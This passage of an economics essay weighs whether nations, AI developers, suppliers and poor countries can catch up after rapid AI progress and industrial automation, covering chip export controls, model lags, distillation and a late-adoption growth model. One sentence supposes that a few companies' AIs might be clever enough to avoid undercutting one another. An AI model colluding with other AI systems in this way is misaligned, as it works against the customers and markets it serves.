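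### Would followers have enough computing power?

A follower needs chips to develop good AI and more chips to run it. Even with software as efficient as a human brain, a follower with a tenth of the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run only about one million virtual workers, far too few for a country like China, which has more than 100 million manufacturing workers. If software levelled off at 100 times that efficiency, the same chips could run 100 million virtual workers. A large software explosion would leave followers further behind while it lasted, but they would need fewer chips to run their factories afterwards, provided they could get the software.

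China has much less computing power than the United States. In Epoch AI's 2025 sample of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%, although the sample covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The gap in models is smaller. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

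Copying explains part of the difference. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose developers copied and improved on American training methods. Fast growth in the supply of chips also explains part of it. If the world's AI computing power grows 3.3 times a year, a country with a fifth as much as the leader is only about 16 months behind. During a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips, a follower couldn't make up a shortage by waiting 16 months, so China's lag may be longer than seven months.

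### Export controls and other obstacles

The leader could try to keep followers from getting good AI at all. Export controls are a milder way to do this than sabotage, and the United States already uses them.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rules have changed several times. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case, but it continued to block Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. China's government has pressed companies to use Chinese chips.

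Binder wrote in August 2026 that the American government had also placed temporary export controls on an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a few days after its release. Controls on models could matter more to most followers than controls on chips, because a country that can't develop its own AI has to rent someone else's.

The effect of chip controls depends on how fast industry is growing. Suppose they lengthen a follower's lag from six months to a year. If industry doubles every year, the follower's output relative to the leader's is 29% lower than it would have been without them. If industry doubles every three months, it is 75% lower. Chip controls are therefore most damaging when rapid AI progress and industrial transformation overlap. If industrial transformation comes later, the controls might do little lasting harm, and a long industrial phase would give China time to build more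 of its own chips.

Controls also cost the leader money. Davidson points out that a ban on selling AI services abroad could send American companies' customers to Chinese rivals. Other countries can also retaliate. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which many robots need for their motors, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some of them.

Sytsma tested how well a follower could slow the leader, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. One set of measures restricted the leader's access to advanced computing and made it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. The strongest version of these measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases where AI progress wasn't self-reinforcing, but in only 12% of those where it was. Acting earlier generally worked better.

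The 93% is probably optimistic, because in the simulations the measures simply change the numbers that govern the leader's growth. A real follower with a fifth of the leader's income would need to control something the leader couldn't quickly replace. China might have that control through its magnets, and the Netherlands through ASML, but most countries have nothing comparable.

### When a larger industrial base makes up for a late start

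So far the follower has been behind only in AI. If it has more factories than the leader, it can start later and still produce more. Suppose the leader has industry run by AGI one year before the follower does. The follower's industry stays the same size during that year, and then both grow at the same rate. With a lag of L, a doubling time of D, and a follower whose industrial base is b times as large as the leader's, the leader's advantage is

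2^(L/D) / b.

The table shows the leader's output as a multiple of the follower's, for a lag of one year.

| Follower's industrial base | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Same size as the leader's | 2 | 16 |
| Three times as large | 0.67 | 5.3 |

A country that starts a year after the leader but with three times as many factories produces 1.5 times as much as the leader if output doubles every year. If output doubles every three months, the leader completes four doublings before the follower starts, and the follower's extra factories can't make up for that. The two countries produce the same amount if output doubles every 7.6 months.

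Most estimates of growth in the first years are slower than that. If the first doubling took 4.3 years, as in one version of Binder's model, the leader would grow by less than a fifth during its one-year head start, and the follower with the larger base would still produce about two and a half times as much as the leader.

The follower could lose this position later. If doubling times shorten from a year to three months, and the follower reaches each stage a year after the leader, the leader's industry goes from 0.67 times the size of the follower's to 5.3 times. The follower would be less likely to lose its position if industry sped up mainly through practice, because the country with more factories would gain practice faster, or if the follower could quickly copy the leader's improvements.

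The example also assumes that the follower's factories are as useful for automated growth as the leader's. If the follower could convert only a third of its factories, its advantage would disappear. Ownership matters too. Davidson asks whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's factories and machines. If they did, a country could have the largest industrial base while much of the profit went abroad, though its government could still tax the factories' output.

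### China's industrial position

China is the most important real example of a country that might trail in AI but lead in industry. In 2024, it produced a little over a quarter of the world's manufactured goods by value and generated about a third of the world's electricity. According to the International Federation of Robotics, its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots that year, 54% of the world total. The American shares were about a sixth of manufacturing, a seventh of electricity and 6% of robot installations.

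For each measure, the table compares China with the United States and shows the longest lag in AI that China's larger base could offset if that measure were the right one.

| Measure in 2024 | China's figure as a multiple of the American one | Lag offset if output doubles every year | Lag offset if output doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing output by value | 1.6 | 8 months | 2 months |
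| Electricity generation | 2.3 | 14 months | 4 months |
| New industrial robots | 8.6 | 37 months | 9 months |

If industry doubled every year, China could make up for a lag of about eight months, even on the least favourable measure. Eight months is slightly longer than the average lag of its best models since 2023. If industry doubled every three months, only China's lead in robots would be large enough to offset a seven-month lag.

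None of the measures is ideal. Robot installations show how quickly China is adding robots, but most of them can do only a narrow range of work. Manufacturing output by value includes clothes and furniture, which do little to help build more factories. Machinery and metals are more important for building factories, and China already makes about 12 times as much steel as the United States.

Electricity may be the most useful comparison, because power stations are slow to build. Even at the pace in Binder's model, the United States would need almost four and a half years after AGI arrived to generate as much electricity as China did in 2024. China would probably be adding power stations too. In 2024, its electricity use grew by more than Germany uses in a year.

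The United States compares better with China if it works closely with its allies. Together with the European Union, Japan and South Korea, it manufactures considerably more by value than China does. These countries also make many of the most advanced machines used in chip factories. But they would have to share AI and agree on where to build, and the United States would lose much of this advantage if its government kept the best AI at home.

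### Could authoritarian states lose the race to AGI and still lead in industry?

Davidson and William MacAskill discuss this question in Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, along with whether authoritarian governments have a structural advantage in the industrial explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that they might, because they may be able to reinvest more of what their countries produce and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an industrial explosion could then shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively.

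They give an example of how much saving could matter. Suppose automated factories could double in number every two years if they made nothing but more factories. If they devoted 75% of their capacity to this, their number would grow by 75% every two years and double in about 2.5 years. China now invests about 40% of its output and the United States a little over 20%. Doubling would take 4.1 years at 40% and 7.6 years at 20%. A country that invested 40% but started a year later, with the same amount of industry, would overtake one that invested 20% about 2.2 years after the earlier country started.

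But present investment rates are a poor guide to what countries would do after AGI, when robots would make investment much more profitable. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of what their machines produce to keep up with one another. If the United States also invested 40%, its one-year head start would keep it about 18% ahead. It could also borrow from abroad. And a high rate of investment doesn't help much if the money goes into buildings nobody needs.

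Faster permits could matter just as much. Suppose a country develops AGI a year before its rival but takes two years longer to approve its first factories and power stations. Its industry then starts growing a year after its rival's. If both start from equal industrial bases and output doubles every year, it will produce half as much as its rival. Similarly, Binder expects that if the United States gave up automated industry and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base.

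MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country that waived permits altogether would soon have most of the world's industry. They expect this prospect to put strong economic and military pressure on other governments to build faster. Binder adds that if one American state banned the robots, companies could build in another. Authoritarian countries would then keep their advantage only until democracies responded.

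Democracies can sometimes respond quickly in an obvious emergency. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany planned and built its first terminal for importing liquefied gas in about ten months. But that was a single project, and an industrial explosion would require thousands of mines, power lines and factories. Voters might see little reason to accept them in the first years, when growth was still modest. Authoritarian governments could hesitate too, for instance if they feared unrest among workers who lost their jobs.

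The advantage also depends on which authoritarian state is trying to catch up. China already has the factories and many of the engineers, and it develops its own AI. Saudi Arabia has energy and money but would have to import most of its machines and probably its AI, so export controls could delay it much longer than China. Many other authoritarian states have neither the industry nor the money to buy it.

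An industrial lead wouldn't necessarily bring a lead in technology. The podcast also discusses the idea that a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could be 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. That seems doubtful where countries trade and copy each other. The American economy is about six times as large as Germany's, and German technology isn't decades behind. If the two sides had similar technology, though, the one with more factories could make more weapons. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce its rivals in everything from artillery shells to drones, while needing no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers.

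## How would the order affect trailing firms?

A firm has less time to catch up than a country because it may lose all its customers to a rival and can go bankrupt, while a country that falls behind keeps its land, workers and tax revenue. How much the order of the two explosions matters to a firm depends on whether it develops AI, supplies equipment that others need, or just uses AI in its ordinary work.

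### How far behind are trailing AI developers?

Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many trailing developers, especially Chinese ones, release open-weight models, so the gap between the two types is a rough guide to how far behind these developers are. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

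The four-month figure is a low estimate of the followers' lag. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the average lag is six months. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, perhaps because developers of open-weight models train more heavily for the public tests.

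Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks. On long attacks against simulated company networks, it only matched one almost seven months old. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, so the lag may not be shrinking any more.

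### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose a follower matches each of the leader's scores on some test three months later. If the leader rises from 50 to 60 in three months, the follower is then at 50, 10 points behind. If the leader rises to 80 over the next three months, the follower is then at 60, and the gap has grown to 20 points even though the lag is still three months.

Something like this may have happened in 2026. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind a closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model 60. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, so the lag was still about three months. But Tom's Hardware's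 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the index and the best closed model 65. The gap in points had doubled from 9 to 18, although Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, which may explain part of the increase.

A software explosion would have a much larger effect. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer four months behind the leader has a bit less than half the leader's effective compute. If three years of progress happen in one, it has a tenth as much as the leader, and if ten years happen in one, it has about a two-thousandth.

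### How followers keep up

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with so much less computing power stay within months of the leaders.

One way trailing firms could catch up is by learning from published results. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less computing power. But even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need about three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

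Followers can also train their models on a better model's answers, which is often called distillation. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's computing power go several times further. But the copies are worse than the original, especially if they are small. DeepSeek-R1 answered 71.5% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for a copy almost as large and 33.8% for a very small one.

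Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, but this helps leaders as well as followers, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and expects the gap to widen if leading companies use their best AI to speed up their own research.

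All three kinds of help would probably become scarcer during a software explosion. A leader might use its best models internally for months before selling access, so followers would have no answers to copy during that time. It would also have less reason to publish, and departing employees would know less of what mattered if AI did the research. Leaders are already making distillation harder. Tom's Hardware suggests that this and tighter rules on renting chips in other Asian countries could leave Chinese developers as much as nine months behind.

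If industrial transformation came after rapid AI progress, trailing developers could catch up once progress slowed, but they might not make much money. If several companies sold equally good AI, competition would push its price down towards the cost of running it. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips could then sell only about a tenth as much. More of the profit would go to firms that owned something scarce, such as chip factories or the machines inside them.

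### Can essential suppliers hold out for more?

ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is the clearest case. Suppose the leading AI developer could improve ASML's machines enough to bring in an extra $10 billion a month for two years, or $240 billion in total, but only with ASML's help. Economists often assume that each side gets what it could earn without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds.

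| Situation | ASML without a deal | Leader without a deal | ASML with a deal | Leader with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second developer has equally good AI after six months | $180bn | $0 | $210bn | $30bn |
| No second developer appears, and the leader can't replace ASML | $0 | $0 | $120bn | $120bn |
| No second developer appears, and the leader can replace ASML in six months | $0 | $180bn | $30bn | $210bn |

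In the top row, ASML can refuse the leader's offer, wait six months and let two developers compete for its help. The example assumes that competition would then let ASML keep all the gains. If ASML had to give half the gains to the second developer, it could still get $165 billion from the leader.

Kokotajlo thinks the leader could get around ASML within six months, which puts him close to the bottom row, but some of the methods he suggests would be difficult. A foundation set up to protect ASML can acquire enough voting shares to block a hostile takeover, and the Dutch government would probably object too. ASML also owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors for its machines, so Zeiss might be reluctant to supply a competitor. Davidson points out that if the leader spent months replacing ASML, the second developer could work with ASML and partly catch up.

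TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is in a slightly weaker position because Samsung and Intel also make them, and the leader could offer to improve their factories instead. But TSMC has far more working factories and experienced engineers, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Davidson thinks many other companies in the chip industry have about as much market power as TSMC.

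If AI progress comes before industrial transformation, such suppliers benefit, because several developers would have similar AI by the time industry needed large numbers of new machines. An overlap is riskier for them but might not be bad at first. A developer only six months ahead would lose its whole lead if negotiations took six months, so it might pay a great deal for a quick agreement. The supplier would lose this bargaining power if it came to believe that no second developer would catch up in time.

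Kokotajlo argues that makers of ordinary robots, parts and raw materials would find it hard to act together against the leader, and this seems right, because most suppliers have many competitors. A firm that makes standard electric motors can't charge much more when a dozen others will sell at the old price. These firms would do better if AI developers also had to compete. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* suggests that a single American AI company could charge German manufacturers monopoly prices, but if several companies competed, the manufacturers might keep most of the gains. One reply was that there may be only a few such companies, and their AIs might be clever enough to avoid undercutting one another.

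### Would it hurt ordinary firms to adopt AI late?

Inefficient firms often survive for a long time. Chad Syverson reported in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top in productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. The less productive plants may survive because they have loyal customers, a good location or a slightly different product.

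The productivity gap between the best firms and the rest has also grown. In *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal studied firms in 24 countries. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by about 2.8% a year among the most productive 5% of firms in each industry and by 0.6% among the others. Over 12 years, that would widen the gap by about 30%. This suggests that new methods spread slowly even when anyone can buy the technology. It doesn't show that individual leaders stayed ahead, because the top 5% aren't the same firms every year.

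So far, firms slow to adopt AI don't seem to have lost much. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit. In the survey of more than 5,000 executives mentioned earlier, nine in ten saw no effect on productivity or employment. Such surveys rely on managers' impressions and could miss a small group of firms that have gained a lot.

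Most firms also don't need the best model. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), businesses were already moving to cheaper Chinese models for routine work before Kimi K3 came out in July. The research firm RedMonk, whose analysis appears in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, argues that a model only needs to be good enough to be useful. It thinks closed models reached that point in November 2025 and open-weight models between April and July 2026. It also cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of company usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. That figure overstates Chinese models' importance, since most companies that use Claude probably don't buy it through OpenRouter.

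Waiting can save money. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. A late adopter could therefore start with a cheap model and copy what had worked for other firms. But it would still need time to reorganise its work, and buying AI wouldn't remove that need.

How much a firm loses by waiting depends on how fast its rivals improve. If AI lowers rivals' costs by 2% a year, a firm that starts two years late has costs about 4% higher, which many firms could survive. If robots and AI halve rivals' costs every year, the late firm's costs are four times as high, and it will probably close unless its customers can't easily switch. If industrial transformation followed rapid AI progress, the danger would come at different times in different industries. An accounting firm sells mental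 work, so a rival could undercut it soon after AGI arrived. A steelworks might have several more years, and by then it could buy AI about as good as its rivals had. If industrial transformation overlapped with AI progress, both firms could be in trouble at once.

### Could one company outgrow the world?

In an appendix to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson says he thinks it is unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single AI company could come to produce more than half of the world's output. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by being the first to automate its research, then using its lead to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. Once it had the monopoly, it would control nearly all the world's mental work, adjusted for quality.

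It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival caught up. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. Suppose instead that it acquires $1 trillion of self-reproducing machinery and has nine months of its monopoly left. The table shows how far it would get if everyone else's capital stayed the same.

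| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |

Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, so he bet against the company. He later decided he should have looked at the end of the software explosion, when AI would be better and robots would have had longer to improve. The scenario he then found most plausible began with about $250 billion of machinery, a six-month lead and a doubling time of one month. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would have only $16 trillion of machinery after six months. But if each doubling took about 79% as long as the one before, as in the earlier example of robots, it would pass $400 trillion in about four and a half months. Davidson would still bet against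 it.

A company has some advantages over a country. It can refuse sales that would help its rivals, whereas a government would have to stop many separate companies from making them. AGI might also let companies grow larger than they usually can. Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that firms stop growing partly because large numbers of people are hard to coordinate, and that AGI could greatly reduce this problem.

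The biggest obstacle is probably the government. A company about to own most of the world's factories could also make most of the world's weapons, so its government would have strong reasons to step in. The company couldn't hide what it was doing, because it would need land, electricity and permits for trillions of dollars' worth of machinery. Kokotajlo thinks the company might win the government over, for example by proposing to pool all the country's AI chips in one project to beat China, with the company's own models and managers in charge.

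If industrial transformation followed rapid AI progress, the company would probably fail even if nobody intervened, because rivals would have similar AI before its factories had doubled more than once or twice. If the two overlapped, it could succeed only if its machines doubled in number about every month while it still had a monopoly. If each depended on the other, it would have to keep selling AI to pay for more chips and power stations, and its customers would own much of the new industry.

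## What would each order mean for poor countries?

Most poor countries will use AI that others develop, so how good their own AI is matters less to them than how soon machines become cheaper than their workers. If AI automates mental work many years before physical work, poor countries might do well for a while by making goods for export. If capable robots follow within a few years, automated factories abroad could undercut them before they have industrialised.

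### A model of late adoption

Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries, estimated the cost of adopting AI late in Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). He gives the mathematics in a technical note, *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026). Output in his model is

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f),

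where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and f is the share of tasks that machines do. This is the task model from earlier with an elasticity of 1, which is more favourable to growth than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. Because f is also the exponent on machines, doubling the machines raises output by 32% when they do 40% of tasks, by 87% when they do 90%, and by 100% when they do everything.

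The automated share rises along an S-shaped curve. Machine costs fall steadily, and most tasks are of middling difficulty, so automation starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again when only the hardest tasks are left. A poor country follows the same curve D years later:

f_poor(t) = f_frontier(t − D).

(In earlier formulas D was a doubling time, but here it is a lag.)

The lag comes from costs. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a worker. Suppose machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour in the poor country. Firms there have to wait until machine costs have fallen by a further factor of ten. If costs halve every three years,

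D = 3 × log₂(10) ≈ 10 years.

Latham-Proença describes a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, so the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. The difference in wages alone would imply a lag of 15 years between the two cities. But workers with worse equipment usually get less done, and if the worker in Lilongwe did a third as much, the lag would be about ten years.

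### What a ten-year lag costs

In his central case, the richest economies and China take 15 years to automate everything, other low- and middle-income countries follow ten years later, and fully automated economies grow by 18% a year. The table's figures come from his equations. The last column compares the same developing countries under immediate adoption and under the ten-year lag.

| Year | Human tasks automated at the frontier | Human tasks automated in developing countries | Frontier growth | Income with immediate adoption, as a multiple of income with the lag |
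|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 0% | 4.4% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 76% | 0% | 12% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 100% | 24% | 18% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 100% | 76% | 18% | 4.4 |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 18% | 5.0 |

The gap keeps growing for ten years after the frontier has finished automating. It then stays at about five to one, because both paths grow equally fast. Latham-Proença values the lost income at about $1.2 quadrillion today, roughly 11 years of current world output, and each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion.

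Developing countries still become much richer in this model, even with the lag. Their average income rises from $4,200 a person to about $22,000 after 25 years, compared with about $8,000 if AI added nothing to growth and about $108,000 with immediate adoption. The loss from the lag is therefore mostly a missed gain, and its size depends heavily on the growth rate.

The 18% comes from a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines produce half their own value each year, 10% of them wear out, and the economy invests 56% of its output (0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18). An economy growing at that rate doubles in a little under four years. Damon Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. At that pace, a ten-year lag would lead to a gap of about 50 to one. But whatever made machines improve that quickly would probably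 shorten the lag too.

Latham-Proença based the ten-year lag mainly on Comin and Mestieri's history of how technologies spread. Poor countries got the internet, personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after rich ones, and he added a few years because poor countries used new technology less even after they got it. He also takes lags of 15 and 20 years seriously.

### Why would poor countries adopt late?

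Low wages are one of four reasons he gives. Another is that rich economies do more mental work, which AI will probably automate first. Banking, law and software make up much of American output, while Mali relies more on farming and mining.

Machines also cost more to buy and run in poor countries. Governments and firms there pay higher interest rates, and these could rise further if investors moved their money to fast-growing rich countries. Finally, automation needs reliable electricity, good internet connections and managers who can reorganise a firm. A Chinese car factory full of robots can easily add a better one, but Zambia would first have to build a comparable car industry.

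Three of these reasons are mainly about physical machines. An AI adviser on a phone needs little capital and could replace some of the missing managers and engineers. Latham-Proença left the remaining reason, the mix of mental and physical work, out of the formula for D to keep the model simple. The ten-year lag therefore fits robots better than AI that does mental work.

### If physical work stays human for years

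Latham-Proença accepts that his argument becomes "much less important" if machines can't do physical work. Growth at the frontier would then level off earlier, and poor countries could specialise in exporting physical goods because they have many young workers. The next table shows how much the final gap depends on the share of human tasks that machines eventually take over.

| Human tasks eventually automated | Final growth rate at the frontier | Gap with a five-year lag | Gap with a ten-year lag | Gap with a 20-year lag |
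|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 12% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24 |

The 50% row roughly represents a world where AI does all mental work and no physical work, since mental work accounts for a little over half of what American workers earn, by Jones and Tonetti's figures. Even this row probably exaggerates growth, because tasks that only people can do would hold back output more if the elasticity were below 1.

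The gap would also be smaller if poor countries earned more from exports as physical work became scarce. A clothing firm in Ethiopia could use AI to design products, find customers, plan production and train its staff. The earlier comparison of cotton mills suggests that better management may be a large part of what such firms need. If AI helped Ethiopian workers catch up with foreign ones, Ethiopia would become a more attractive place for factories.

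In the model, however, more productive workers make the lag longer. If AI doubled what each worker in Lilongwe produced while wages stayed the same, robots would take another three years to become worthwhile there. Those years would count as a loss in the model, although the country would be better off. A long wait for robots is much less harmful when it's due to productive workers than when it's due to power cuts.

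There is some evidence that AI advice can help people who do physical work. Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) report in *Unlocking the Potential* (2026) that AI farming advice, some of it sent by text message, has raised yields and incomes by more than 10%. Africa's productivity is furthest behind in farming, so gains like these could matter a lot if they spread. Early successes don't show that they will, since farmers also need fertiliser, credit and roads.

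Specialising in physical work wouldn't help every poor country. India and the Philippines export programming and call-centre work, which AI could take over first. Plumbing and construction are physical but hard to export. Displaced office workers in rich countries would compete for some physical jobs. New exporters would also have to compete with China and Vietnam, which already have factories, ports and suppliers.

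They would also need enough time. At 8% growth a year, a country's income would slightly more than double in ten years and reach 4.7 times its starting level in 20. A ten-year delay before robots arrived would therefore be valuable, but too short for most poor countries to become rich. They might best use the time to build power stations, ports and technical schools, which they would still need once robots arrived.

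### Is the factory route already closing?

Manufacturing has become a less dependable way out of poverty even without AGI. The economist Dani Rodrik found in *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016) that manufacturing's share of jobs now tends to peak earlier, and at much lower incomes, than it did in the countries that industrialised first. Latin America was hit especially hard, while Asian countries and exporters of manufactured goods mostly avoided the problem. Rodrik thought foreign competition and labour-saving technology were both responsible.

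*Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle* (Diao, Ellis, McMillan and Rodrik, 2021) found a related problem among firms in Ethiopia and Tanzania. Larger firms became more productive but hired few people, while small firms hired many people without becoming much more productive. The larger firms used more machinery than would be expected in countries with so many available workers, probably because exporters need that technology to compete.

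This evidence weakens the case for specialising in physical work, but it comes from a period when mental work was expensive. If AI made physical work scarce worldwide, demand for factory workers might rise again. But machine designs come mostly from countries where labour is expensive, and AI would make it cheaper to design machines that need fewer workers. Poor countries would benefit most if robots were hard to make for some reason that better design couldn't fix.

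The number of people who need work makes this more urgent. By 2030, sub-Saharan Africa will account for about half the people joining the world's labour force, and Schindler and colleagues estimate that it will need up to 15 million new jobs a year.

### If robots arrive soon afterwards

Low wages would remain an advantage for a time after robots could do factory work. In the example of Seattle and Lilongwe, hiring enough people in Lilongwe to do one Seattle worker's job costs about $6,000 a year, while the robot costs $50,000. Ignoring transport and other costs, goods from Lilongwe would stay competitive until the robot's cost fell to an eighth of that. This would take about nine years if costs halved every three years, and about three if they halved every year.

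Robots could also be much cheaper from the start. At Binder's price of $30,000, a robot body that lasted three years and worked round the clock would cost about $2,500 a year for each full-time worker it replaced, not counting electricity, computing and repairs. Factories in Lilongwe could then lose their export customers almost immediately.

But robots this cheap would be worth using in Lilongwe too. The worst period for a poor country comes when robots are cheap enough abroad for foreign firms to take its customers, but still too expensive at home. If high interest rates and unreliable electricity doubled the cost of a robot in Lilongwe, and costs halved every three years, firms there would automate three years after foreign firms using robots had undercut them. If the same problems raised the cost eightfold, the delay would be nine years. Better electricity and cheaper loans would shorten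 this period, but keeping wages low would not.

Rasmus Andersen's worry about losing the low-wage route applies most strongly here. A country that lost its exports before it had saved enough to buy robots would have to borrow or depend on foreign owners.

Coefficient Giving considers whether trade could make up for this. Latham-Proença expects poor countries to sell more minerals, energy and holidays to an automated world, but doesn't see why Ethiopia's clothing industry would do better than it does now. Mineral exports could matter a great deal to a country like Zambia, which has large copper deposits, but much less to countries without such resources. Mining also might not employ many people once robots could do it.

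If unions and regulators in rich countries blocked robots, less regulated poor countries might adopt them sooner. Latham-Proença thinks competition between the United States, China and Europe makes strict regulation unlikely. Even under strict regulation, he expects Gulf states and richer middle-income countries such as Russia to benefit before very poor ones.

### Would the gap close afterwards?

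Coefficient Giving describes four possible futures after the gap has opened:

- **Plateau:** everyone keeps growing quickly, and the gap stays at about five to one.
- **Fade:** growth at the frontier slows down again, and poor countries catch up as their own boost arrives.
- **Singularity:** growth keeps accelerating, and the gap keeps widening.
- **Convergence:** poor countries grow faster than rich ones while growth stays high everywhere.

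In the fade, poor countries lose income for several decades but not permanently, as in the earlier example of a leader that stops growing because it has run out of sunlight. In the singularity, the gap between rich and poor countries could become permanent if rich countries used their advantage to take control of land, resources or political institutions.

Convergence would be best for poor countries, but Latham-Proença thinks it would require growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy. Machines, by contrast, have owners and cost money. The usual economic reason to expect convergence is that an extra machine adds more to output in a country with many workers and few machines, which gives investors a reason to build there. That reason would also disappear once machines could do every task, because the number of workers would no longer affect what a machine can produce. Poor countries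 would then have to attract investors with sunlight, minerals, land or fast permits.

Andersen's point about countries that never fully adopted earlier technologies is also a problem for the model, which assumes that even Mali eventually automates as much as the United States. Latham-Proença admits that this is probably too optimistic. If poor countries stopped after automating 75% of human tasks, his equations imply that they would grow about six percentage points a year more slowly than with full automation. The gap would then double about every 12 years instead of levelling off. Wars, unreliable electricity or bad government could therefore hold a country back more than a ten-year delay would.

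### What do mainstream forecasts imply?

Most economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. If it added half a percentage point, a poor country that adopted AI ten years late would be about 5% poorer than if it had adopted it immediately. That gap would hardly depend on whether AI automated mental or physical work first.

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses an IMF model of the world economy to estimate AI's effects over ten years. It scales each region's productivity gain by how many of its jobs overlap with what AI can do, how well prepared the region is for AI, and whether it has access to the technology. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries. The table shows how much AI adds to the level of GDP after ten years.

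| Region | Low productivity growth | High productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Even in the high case, American output rises by only about 2.6% relative to output in low-income countries. If export restrictions halved the productivity gains of poorer countries other than China, the American gain would be more than three times, rather than twice, that of low-income countries. Better preparation would reduce the difference but not eliminate it.

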